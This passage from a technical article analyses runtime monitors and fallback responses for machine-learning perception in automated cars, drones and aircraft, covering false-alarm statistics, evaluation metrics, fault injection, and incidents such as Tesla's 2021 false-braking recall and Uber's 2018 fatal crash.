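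Cutting power to the motors, a drone's equivalent of an emergency stop, can be the most dangerous response. A drone that does this 20 m above the ground falls for 2 s and hits the ground at about 20 m/s (71 km/h). Hovering is safer, but it requires working motors, working motion sensors and a charged battery. Landing also requires clear ground below, and the failed check may be on the camera used to detect people there. Cutting power makes sense once the drone has landed, or as a last resort if it is out of control above empty ground.

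### False alarms and the cost of waiting

If a monitor wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of the example car's 72,000 frames an hour, it raises 72 false alarms an hour. That may be acceptable if the car only discards a result, but not if it brakes hard each time.

Engineers often require confirmation, for example three alarms in a row, before the system responds. False alarms cluster, as late frames do, because a shadow that causes one will probably still be there 50 ms later. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about 72,000 × 0.001³ = 0.00007 times an hour, or once in 14,000 hours. In the table, the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 percent of frames, and only the chance that a false alarm repeats in the next frame varies. Each unbroken run of alarms triggers at most one response.

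| Chance of a repeat | Responses per hour to the first alarm | Responses per hour to the third in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 72 | 0.00007 |
| 10% | 65 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 36 | 9 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 3.2 |

If the chance of a repeat is 50 percent, the car responds wrongly about every seven minutes, more than 100,000 times as often as predicted by the calculation that assumes independence. If the chance is 95 percent, waiting for the third alarm prevents only about a tenth of the wrong responses.

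Waiting for three alarms in a row also takes three frames, or 150 ms, half of the example car's allowance, and it can miss real errors. If the monitor detects 80 percent of bad frames, each independently, it will almost certainly raise at least one alarm in the six frames available, but it has only an 82 percent chance of raising three in a row.

A graded response partly avoids this problem. At the first alarm, the car can stop accelerating and bring the brake pads into contact with the discs, and at the third it can brake fully. The car then loses only a little speed if the first alarm is false, and its brakes are nearly ready if the danger is real. Uber's test car in the fatal 2018 crash, by contrast, withheld hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

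### When the car may resume

The car also needs a rule for ending its response. Suppose a monitor scores the quality of each frame and rejects anything below 0.50. In patchy fog the scores might be 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48, and a car that reacted to each one would apply and release its brakes several times a second. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a higher threshold for resuming than for stopping. For example, the car could stop when the score falls below 0.50 and resume only after the score has stayed above 0.70 for two seconds. The drawback is that the car sometimes waits when it could safely drive.

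Stop-and-go behaviour appears in crash reports. Song and colleagues put 13 of their 168 crashes in a group called "hesitation", in which the car stopped and moved off, and in some cases stopped again, before another road user hit it. All 13 happened at intersections. The analysis does not link these crashes to a monitor switching on and off, and some of the cars may have been waiting for a gap in traffic.

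Latching is stricter because the car stays stopped until someone or something resets it. This suits faults that can seem to disappear without a repair, such as a loose connector. It also suits alarms that end for the wrong reason, as in the simulation where the alarm stopped because every sensor had stopped detecting the deer. A single rejected frame should not trigger a latch, because the car would soon be stuck.

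Rules differ on who may reset the latch. As Kröger and Brettin report, EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone, but the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction. Under German and Swiss rules, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres that the car proposes for its return to traffic. If the automated system can't move the car, Swiss rules require a driver on site.

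A car that is kept stopped may block a lane until a tow truck arrives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 791 US crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Jang attributes the difference to operators recovering any vehicle that cannot resume automated driving, even without serious damage.

### When two responses conflict

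Several checks can fail at once and call for different responses. For braking, a simple rule is to apply the strongest deceleration requested, although this can endanger the traffic behind. Steering commands cannot be combined so easily. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it. One controller must have priority and take sole control of the steering.

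Avoiding an imminent collision should normally take priority over other responses. If a lidar fault makes the car pull over and a person is standing on the shoulder, the emergency brake has to interrupt the manoeuvre. Once the person has moved away, the car should continue pulling over instead of returning to normal driving. But emergency braking should not always take priority. In the openpilot simulation, the emergency brake sometimes overrode the driver's steering and so prevented fewer accidents.

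The order of preference among responses also has to depend on which faults have occurred. A roadside stop may be the best response to a lidar fault, but if the car then can no longer find its position on the map, it may have to stop in its lane. Engineers therefore need to list which parts must still work for each response and have the car choose the least dangerous response still available.

### Rear-end collisions after an automated stop

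In 40 percent of the Californian crashes that Song and colleagues studied, the automated car stopped and another road user then hit it. Most of these stops were probably ordinary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes one group of eight rear-end collisions. The Waymo car had stopped for a traffic control, such as a red light, in six of them and was slowing gradually in the other two. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) also finds that waiting at a signal is the most common pattern when another vehicle hits a stopped automated car.

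To find out whether automated cars get hit more often than other cars, it is better to compare crash rates per mile. The share of a fleet's crashes that others cause cannot show this, because a fleet that rarely causes crashes will have a high share even if its cars are hit no more often than others. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways. In two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.60, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 1.03 because Waymo had only 13 such crashes. The data therefore give no sign that Waymo's stops caused unusually many rear-end collisions, but they do not firmly establish a reduction.

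Jang avoids the need for mileage by dividing the number of times vehicles hit others by the number of times they are hit. In the more serious rear-end crashes, this ratio was 0.121 for driverless vehicles and 1.000 for human drivers. The method assumes that how often a vehicle is hit depends only on how much it is on the road. If driverless vehicles braked abruptly and doubled their chance of being hit, their ratio would halve even though they hit others just as often.

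Jang looked for signs of this bias in how the cars were moving. The automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 52 percent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven vehicles. It was therefore not stationary unusually often, but it may still have stopped abruptly, since a stationary car could have waited at a light for a minute or braked hard a second earlier. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65 percent of cases and the human-driven one in 6 percent. Automated cars may therefore stop where drivers expect them to keep moving, though picking up passengers could also explain the difference.

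To measure the danger of fallback stops, researchers would need to know how many there were, where they happened and how long each lasted. One collision per 1,000 stops would be a hundred times the risk of one per 100,000. None of these studies counts fallback stops. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that most operators do not disclose their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues note that the US has no national requirement to report it.

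### Stopping on any doubt or continuing with less

One argument for stopping on any doubt is that perception can fail without triggering an alarm. Evidence that a car has missed one pedestrian doesn't show how many others it is missing, and driving on puts those people at risk. Stopping also needs fewer working parts than continuing, so engineers can test it more thoroughly. Finally, if cars may continue after an alarm, their developers have a commercial reason to treat more faults as minor.

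However, stopping can move the danger to other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of automated cars that blocked roads without hitting anything. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach. In Austin in 2026, one reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. The reports do not show how common such events are, but they show that a fault affecting a whole fleet can block a neighbourhood, a risk that an analysis of one car would miss.

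Continuing slowly can also expose other drivers to less risk than stopping in the lane. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use a motorway lane at 30 m/s, and the faulty car is 2 km from an exit. If it stops in the lane for ten minutes, about 167 vehicles have to avoid it. If it drives to the exit at 10 m/s, the trip takes 200 s and about 37 vehicles catch up with it, approaching at a relative speed of 20 m/s instead of 30.

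This comparison assumes that the faulty car can still detect the road ahead. If one of several sensors has failed and the developers have tested the car without it, driving slowly to an exit is a designed mode with known limits. If the monitor has rejected the only camera, no such testing supports driving on, and the car should stop, even in a bad place. Kröger and Brettin add that a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane if it keeps moving, or a remote operator may lose the connection halfway. In some situations, both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. They suggest adapting the operational design domain (ODD) so that the car does not drive where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle normal driving there.

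## Measuring how many model failures the checks catch

Stopping a car when the monitor raises an alarm makes it safer only if the model has made a real error. To measure how often alarms coincide with errors, engineers run the model and its monitor on labelled data, where the correct answers are known. They mark each output as right or wrong, note whether the monitor rejected it, and count the outputs in each of the four combinations.

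### Errors caught, errors missed and correct outputs rejected

Suppose the example car's detector processes 1,000 labelled frames and gets 100 of them wrong. The monitor rejects 60 of the wrong results and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Three measures describe this outcome, each as a share of all n cases:

- Safety gain: SG = (wrong outputs rejected) / n = 60 / 1,000 = 6 percent.
- Residual hazard: RH = (wrong outputs accepted) / n = 40 / 1,000 = 4 percent.
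- Availability cost: AC = (correct outputs rejected) / n = 90 / 1,000 = 9 percent.

SG and RH always add up to the model's error rate, which is 10 percent here. The share of errors caught is SG / (SG + RH), which is 60 percent. The share of correct outputs rejected is AC / (1 − SG − RH), which is 10 percent.

In this test, the monitor raises 1.5 false alarms for every error it catches. This ratio is much worse when the detector makes fewer errors. A detector that is wrong on one frame in 1,000 makes 72 errors in an hour's 72,000 frames. The same monitor would catch about 43 of them and reject about 7,200 correct frames, or 167 false alarms for every error caught. Test data on which the detector makes many errors therefore make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in a car with a good detector.

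*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced the three measures in a more general form. It gives every outcome a safety score and a mission score. Safety gain is the average rise in the safety score when the monitor is added, residual hazard is the gap that remains between that score and a perfect model's, and availability cost is the average fall in the mission score. Counting errors is the special case in which all errors do equal harm, so misreading a 30 km/h sign as 20 km/h counts the same as misreading a stop sign as a speed limit.

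In the general form, a monitor can also make things worse. In one example, a drone has lost its position and must pick a landing zone from a camera image. Scored zone by zone, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. Scored by where the drone finally landed, the gain was only 0.108 and the hazard 0.212. If the monitor rejects a safe zone, the drone may have no other to choose, and by default it then stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

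### Why spotting unfamiliar inputs is a different test

Researchers have often tested monitors on telling familiar images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, rather than on catching model errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined whether monitors that do well at the first task also do well at the second in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, presented at AAAI in 2023.

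The first difficulty is deciding which images are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers tested a classifier on photographs they had brightened by increasing amounts. Its accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. These results don't show how bright an image must be to count as OOD, but anyone with the labels can check whether the classifier was right.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting every image from the OOD part of each test set, which they could do because they had assembled the sets themselves. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine OOD sets: three with unknown classes, three with altered images and three with deliberate attacks on the network. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. Even for unknown classes, where every OOD image is an error by definition, the perfect detector missed more than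 7 percent of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more for altered images and attacks, and it rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

The 7 percent depends heavily on how many OOD images the test contains. A classifier that is right on 93 percent of familiar images, tested on 1,000 of those and 1,000 images of unknown classes, makes 70 errors on the familiar images and 1,000 on the others. A perfect OOD detector catches the 1,000, or 93 percent of all the errors. If only one image in 100 is of an unknown class, which seems closer to ordinary driving, the same detector catches 13 percent of the errors.

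Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by OOD detection gave a different order from ranking them by errors caught. A team that chose its monitor from published OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. The box method was clearly the most cautious monitor when judged by errors, but not when judged by OOD detection. They also found an easy way to improve that method. Leaving the network's own mistakes out of the examples used to build the boxes raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with no visible loss of precision.

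Members of the same group later used four methods to set the threshold at which each of 24 monitors rejects an output (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*). They tested the monitors against nine threats, such as blur or unknown classes. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat used in the test, and adding a mixture of other threats did not make up for its absence. A monitor is supposed to protect against threats that nobody foresaw, so results are probably too favourable when the thresholds were tuned on the threat used in the test.

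Tuning a threshold for the wrong score can also fail badly. Dang and colleagues first tuned for F1, a common score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold with the highest F1 rejected every image. Rejecting everything scores well when the model gets most of the tuning images wrong.

Recent papers differ in what they count as a successful detection. Guérin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the phrase for an input that fails to produce the internal features the model relies on. Such an input may be more likely to cause an error, but detection rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

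### Three checks on a runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested three checks together against the errors of one detector. The detector, a small version of YOLOv5, finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on synthetic images made with Google Earth, after discarding the 36 percent that fell outside the operational design domain (ODD). The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 runways that the detector had not seen.

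An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. Under the paper's strict standard, the overlap between the reported box and the true box had to be at least 70 percent of the total area the two boxes covered. The detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the paper also reports that the detector found 78.1 percent of the runways. With one runway per image, that implies errors on at least 21.9 percent of the images, and the paper does not explain the difference.

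The ODD check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. The OOD check used the same four image measurements as the German drone study, and the failure predictor applied the box method to the detector's activations. The percentages below are calculated from the three measures the paper gives for each combination.

| Checks in use | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | All images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
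|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 22.8% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20.3% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Failure predictor | 19.8% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 36.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD and failure predictor | 36.6% | 25.4% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD and failure predictor | 35.1% | 25.3% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 48.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

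The three checks together rejected 40.8 percent of the images and caught 48 percent of the errors, not much more than the 40.8 percent that rejecting as many images at random would have caught. Random rejection catches the same share of errors as it rejects of all images. If the detector is wrong on a share e of all images and a program rejects a share q of them at random, then a share qe of all images is both wrong and rejected, and the program catches qe / e = q of the errors.

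The failure predictor did clearly better than chance. It rejected 10.6 percent of the images and caught 19.8 percent of the errors, or about 88 of 447, where random rejection would have caught 47, give or take 6. The OOD check caught about 91 errors, against 85 by chance, give or take 7, and the ODD check caught 102, against 92 by chance, so both results could be luck. The real uncertainty is larger than these margins because many images show the same runway and are not independent.

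The last column shows that the aircraft gains little. With all three checks, it loses two in five images, and the detector is still wrong on 17.7 percent of the rest. The ODD check and the failure predictor together give almost the same error rate, 17.6 percent, while rejecting far fewer images. In this test, adding the OOD check mainly removed images on which the detector was no more likely to be wrong than on the images it kept.

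The gains from the separate checks nearly add up when the checks run together. Dario and colleagues take this as a sign that the checks complement each other, but the gains from random checks would also nearly add up. Three independent random programs with the same rejection rates as the three checks would together catch 42.5 percent of the errors. The failure predictor's result is stronger evidence that a check does better than chance.

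The ODD check also keeps the runway detector within tested conditions, but the detector was wrong almost as often inside the ODD limits (about 20 percent of images) as outside them (about 22 percent). The drone's person detector did much worse outside its limits, so an ODD check can be far more useful on another system. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for use in safety-critical systems.

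### The same runways with noise, fog and blur

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, and repeated the test without the ODD check. The table shows five of the 15 cases. In each pair of percentages, the first is the share of errors caught and the second is the share of all images rejected. Rejecting the same number of images at random would, on average, catch a share of errors equal to the second percentage.

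| Alteration | Detector wrong on | OOD check | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 100% / 99.8% | 12.2% / 15.3% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 5.8% / 13.2% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 36.8% / 40.0% | 20.7% / 12.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 15.5% / 19.4% | 16.0% / 17.0% |
| Strong brightening | 60.5% | 100% / 100% | 33.7% / 30.2% |

Under mild noise, the out-of-distribution (OOD) check caught every error, but only by rejecting nearly every image, including the 68 percent that the detector had got right. In fog and blur, it did no better than chance. The check recognises unusual conditions but hardly distinguishes the images the detector gets right under them from those it gets wrong.

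This can still be valuable if the condition causes enough errors. Suppose one image in ten has strong noise and the rest are ordinary. The OOD check would then reject 27 percent of the images and catch 45 percent of all errors, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would catch about 27 percent. Dario and colleagues argue that such conditions are rare, so rejecting nearly everything in them is acceptable. That holds for strong noise, where the detector is wrong four times out of five, but it is harder to defend for mild noise, where the aircraft would lose a detector that still works two times out of three.

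The failure predictor looked like the best check on ordinary images but did worse than chance on noisy ones. This is probably because it has no activations to check when noise makes the detector miss the runway completely.

### Road images and a random monitor

Few papers compare their monitors with chance, though the comparison is easy to make. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) includes it. The researchers ran a large YOLOv5 detector on BDD100K, a collection of images from real roads, and trained several classifiers to predict when it would miss an object. The classifiers used only the conditions, such as the weather, time of day and image contrast. One of the monitors they compared gave random answers.

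The random monitor caught about 51 percent of the errors and rejected about 44 percent of the images. A simple statistical classifier caught 39 percent and rejected 39 percent, and a decision tree caught 47 percent and rejected 40 percent. Salvi and colleagues conclude that these two were only as good as the random monitor. A neural network caught about 7 percent and rejected 8 percent, so it was no better. These figures are rough, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but in the paper the sum varies from 39.6 to 47.5 percent.

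Salvi and colleagues' monitor, which learns readable rules about the conditions, reduced availability by far the least. It also rejected only about 3 percent of the images and caught about 4 percent of the errors. In a second test, they counted only misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. Their monitor caught none of these, but the test included only around ten, too few to rank the monitors.

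The earlier paper on metrics contains a similar case. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that used an image classifier's internal features, on ordinary and brightened photographs. Its safety gain was 0.074 and its availability cost was 0.154, which add up to a rejection rate of 22.8 percent of all images. It caught 22.8 percent of the errors, the same share that rejecting images at random at that rate would catch on average.

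### Failure predictors with better scores

Papers on failure predictors usually report the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A high AUROC means that a useful threshold may exist, but an engineer still has to find it and accept the false alarms it produces.

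The lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.704. At its standard threshold it caught 66.1 percent of the frames with an error and rejected 37.0 percent of the correct ones. Since 15 percent of the frames had errors, it rejected about 41 percent of all frames, so it did clearly better than chance. Catching more errors quickly becomes expensive:

| Errors caught | Correct frames rejected |
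|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

When set to catch 99 percent of failures, every version tested rejected more than 90 percent of correct frames. The paper recommends using the monitor as one signal among several, not as an alarm on its own.

Zimmermann and colleagues report that their monitor predicts when a detector will miss someone in an everyday photograph with an AUROC of 0.929. Three OOD methods scored between 0.525 and 0.543 on the same photographs, little better than guessing, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the monitor was trained on examples of failures, while the OOD methods were trained only on images without failures.

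The task may also be easier than it looks, because a monitor could score well partly by recognising crowds. A photograph counts as a failure if the detector misses anyone in it, and the test photographs contain four people on average, so crowded photographs are likely to count as failures. Recognising crowds would be of limited use to the example car, which has to notice when its detector misses a single pedestrian on an otherwise empty street.

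The monitor also helped less on unfamiliar images. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found was 66.1 percent across all images and 71.4 percent in those the monitor accepted. Averaged over six unfamiliar domains, most of them kinds of artwork such as cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. The paper's results support the 85 percent given in its conclusion only for familiar domains, though the conclusion applies that figure to new ones too. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of the failing images their monitor rejected, so its safety gain is unknown.

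In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested which information produced high scores on two driving networks. One network maps the lanes from camera images, and a frame counted as a failure if the network's matched lanes were off by more than 0.5 m on average. The other plans the car's path, and failed if that path was off by more than 2 m on average from the one the recorded car took.

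For the lane map, a monitor that used the network's internal values had an AUROC of 0.780, while one that used only the finished map had 0.825. For the planner, a monitor that used internal values had 0.868, while one that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path had 0.924. Adding the internal values to the better monitor for each task brought no clear improvement. The planner result could be partly circular, because the planned path is used both to predict the error and to define it. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for failures that the monitor could not calculate from its own data, such as touching the road boundary, and again found no clear gain from internal values.

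A monitor that reads only outputs is simpler and may keep working after the network is updated. But even the best lane-map monitor let many failures through. After it rejected the riskiest 20 percent of frames, about 33 percent of the remaining frames were failures. After it rejected 40 percent, 23 percent of the remaining frames were failures.

A single good score can also come from luck in training. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained the same failure predictor three times, changing only the random starting values. The scores were 0.909, 0.962 and 0.500, so one of the three predictors was worthless. The table shows how much the tasks behind these scores differ.

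| Monitor | Model's task | What counts as a failure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Find road users with lidar | A road user missed or misplaced by over 3 m | 0.704 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Find people in photographs | Anyone missed | 0.929 |
| Advani and colleagues, outputs only | Draw a map of the lanes | Average error above 0.5 m | 0.825 |
| Advani and colleagues, outputs and car's motion | Plan the car's path | Average error above 2 m | 0.924 |
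| Arunan J | Sort small photographs into ten classes | Wrong class | 0.790 on average |

The lidar monitor has the lowest score, but its task is the closest to the example car's problem because it has to find missed road users in the car's path, using recordings of real traffic. The scores do not show that the other methods are better, and only a test of all the methods on the same detector and data could show whether they are.

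### Injecting late messages and damaged data

Late messages and damaged data are too rare in normal driving for a useful test, so engineers cause them on purpose. This is called fault injection. For the example car, a test could go like this:

1. Record a drive without faults, as a reference.
2. Repeat it in simulation or on a test bench and introduce one fault, for example by holding back every camera frame for 300 ms, dropping frames, flipping a bit or repeating an old image.
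3. Record whether the monitor raises an alarm within 0.30 s, and whether the car would have broken a safety requirement without it.
4. Repeat the fault at many different moments, because its effect can depend on how the programs' timers happen to line up.

Coverage is the number of harmful faults detected in time, divided by the number of harmful faults injected. Tests close to a limit are the most informative. With a 100 ms timeout, for example, a gap of 95 ms should pass and a gap of 105 ms should trigger the alarm.

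Part 5 of ISO 26262 lists three grades of typical coverage for hardware faults: 60, 90 and 99 percent. For faults on a data bus, it puts a message counter or a timeout alone in the middle grade, and both together with redundant information such as a checksum in the top grade. The standard considers these values achievable, but a team still has to show that its own checks reach them.

A coverage figure means little without a list of the faults injected and the number of each. Suppose the example car's checks detect every stopped message, every long delay and every flipped bit, but never a frozen image with a fresh timestamp. If a team injects 330 of each of the first three faults and ten frozen images, coverage is 99 percent. If it injects 250 of each of the four faults, the same checks cover only 75 percent.

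Tests with injected image faults show how much the result also depends on what is counted. In the paper on metrics, Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. They altered the camera images in 12 ways, including sun flare, smoke and shifted pixels. The monitor checked the image's contrast and the consistency of the detected boxes, and stopped the car whenever it raised an alarm.

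| | Counted by image | Counted by drive |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor had to catch | Detector errors | Collisions |
| Share caught | 76% | 50% |
| Availability cost | 6.5% of images | 80% of driving time |

The monitor did well on individual images, but over whole drives it prevented half of the collisions and kept the car stopped most of the time, because a single false alarm ended the drive. It rejected about 9 percent of the correct images. If those false alarms were independent, the first would come after about 12 of the 220 frames in a drive. The car would have lost less driving time with a gentler response than a full stop, so availability depends on the response as well as on the monitor.

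Catching a high share of injected faults is weak evidence that a monitor will also catch silent failures. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) explains that monitors for hardware errors and software crashes apply a set of rules, while predicting a model's own errors is a different kind of problem. Engineers can list nearly everything that can go wrong with a message, but not the scenes in which a detector will miss a person.

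*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) also argues that developers cannot measure what share of inputs outside a model's intended scope a detector would catch, because they have no representative sample of all such inputs. They can measure the detector's false alarms on ordinary data, but they can estimate its detection rate only for causes they understand. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope cases arise because a car built for Germany has left the country, and a position check detects 99 percent of those. The check therefore detects 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope cases, if the estimate of one half is right.

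Engineers can simulate a silent failure by deleting a pedestrian from the object list, but this makes the test too easy. The detector had already found the deleted pedestrian, who was therefore probably in plain view, with plenty of lidar points to reveal the deletion. Pedestrians that a detector misses on its own are more often distant, partly hidden or poorly lit. Distance and obstruction also reduce the number of lidar points, so a check that finds nearly all deleted pedestrians may find far fewer of the missed ones.

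### How many trials support a claimed rate

A monitor that passes every test may still fail later. If it fails independently in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, an engineer needs enough trials to make this chance at most 5 percent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

One failure during the test does not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of trials by more than half.

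| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

By this rule, 100 runs without a false alarm support a false-alarm rate below 3 percent. Yang and Wang's figure of 3.6 percent for the same number of runs comes from a stricter, two-sided interval. Small tests also give uncertain estimates when the results are mixed. Without the monitor, about 15 percent of the 53 pedestrian simulations, or eight, ended in a collision. The monitor prevented four of these, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 16 to 84 percent.

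Only the model's errors count as trials when measuring the share of errors a monitor catches. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one error in 100, a team has to see it catch 299 errors in a row. The runway detector is wrong so often that about 1,500 images would contain that many errors. A detector that is wrong on one image in 10,000 would need about three million labelled images, so monitors are harder to test on more accurate models.

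Consecutive frames do not count as separate trials either. The 12 frames in which the simulated detector lost the pedestrian in the glare had one cause, so they are closer to one error than to twelve. If the example car's detector missed a pedestrian once every ten hours of driving, collecting 299 misses would take about 3,000 hours. The team would also need a way to find the misses in the recordings without relying on that detector.

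## What accidents, recalls and test reports show

A large robotaxi fleet can collect 3,000 hours of driving in an afternoon. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. At an average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours of driving. But counts of the model's errors rarely become public, so outsiders have to rely on recall filings, accident investigations and the reports California requires from companies testing automated cars.

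### Tesla's false braking

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners who were testing its driver-assistance beta. By the next morning, some of them were reporting false collision warnings and unneeded emergency braking. Tesla described the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which covers 11,728 cars:

1. The car woke from a standby mode in which one of two onboard chips had been asleep.
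2. Communication between the two chips failed.
3. The neural networks that process video on that chip ran less consistently than they should.
4. When other vehicles were nearby, this could produce negative velocities for them, and the car could then brake.

Tesla does not explain how irregular running leads to a negative velocity, but it could happen like this. The example car travels at 15 m/s behind a vehicle doing 12 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 15 cm every 50 ms. A program divides the 15 cm by 0.05 s to get a closing speed of 3 m/s, then subtracts that from the car's speed to get the correct 12 m/s for the vehicle ahead. If five results go missing, the next one arrives after 0.3 s, when the gap has shrunk by 90 cm. If the program still divides by 0.05 s, it gets a closing speed of 18 m/s and a velocity of −3 m/s for the vehicle ahead, as if that vehicle were driving towards the car.

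The timing fault produced a wrong velocity, which led to a brake command, so more than one kind of check could have caught it. A sequence counter or an execution deadline might have detected the irregular timing. A plausibility check might have rejected the velocity, since a change from 12 to −3 m/s in 0.3 s implies a deceleration of 50 m/s². A range check on the brake command would probably have accepted it, because the range must allow emergency braking.

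The filing mentions no such checks, so the cars may have had none, or may have had some that missed the fault. Within hours of the first reports, Tesla started switching off collision warnings and emergency braking on affected cars. These functions stayed off until the cars received corrected software, available from 25 October, which repaired the communication between the chips. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes.

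The company found the problem quickly because drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason. If the same fault had stopped the emergency brake from working, owners might not have noticed until they needed it.

A wrong prediction can also cause unneeded braking. In an incident NHTSA investigated in 2024, another road user came up quickly behind a robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox and moved across the lane behind it. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. The account contains no mention of late or missing data, so a timing check would probably have found nothing.

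### Uber's test car and the one-second wait

In March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and the car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s), according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

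The Uber car detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, but it kept changing how it classified her and did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 s before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and could not use her earlier path to predict where she was going. While it classified her as unknown, it assumed she was standing still.

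At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian would have moved about 6 m in the 4.4 s between detection and recognition. A program can easily measure that movement, but only if it keeps her earlier positions when her label changes. A motion check that relied on the tracker's list would have started again each time the tracker listed her as a new object. A lidar grid has no labels, so it could have shown something moving towards the car's lane throughout.

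After the software detected the emergency, it held back hard braking for one second. Uber's engineers called this feature "action suppression" and had added it to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. At a constant 17.4 m/s, the car was 21 m away 1.2 s before impact. If its brakes needed 0.25 s to take hold and then slowed it at 6 m/s², immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to about 10 m/s and the impact energy to roughly a third. After the wait, only 0.2 s remained, too little for the brakes to take hold.

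Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency brake because its radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors, IEEE Spectrum reported. The operator behind the wheel was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019), and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of people in each test car to one.

Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than 4 s before the impact. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other scenes, because the engineers knew about this crash when they made the changes.

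### 5,328 disengagements in California

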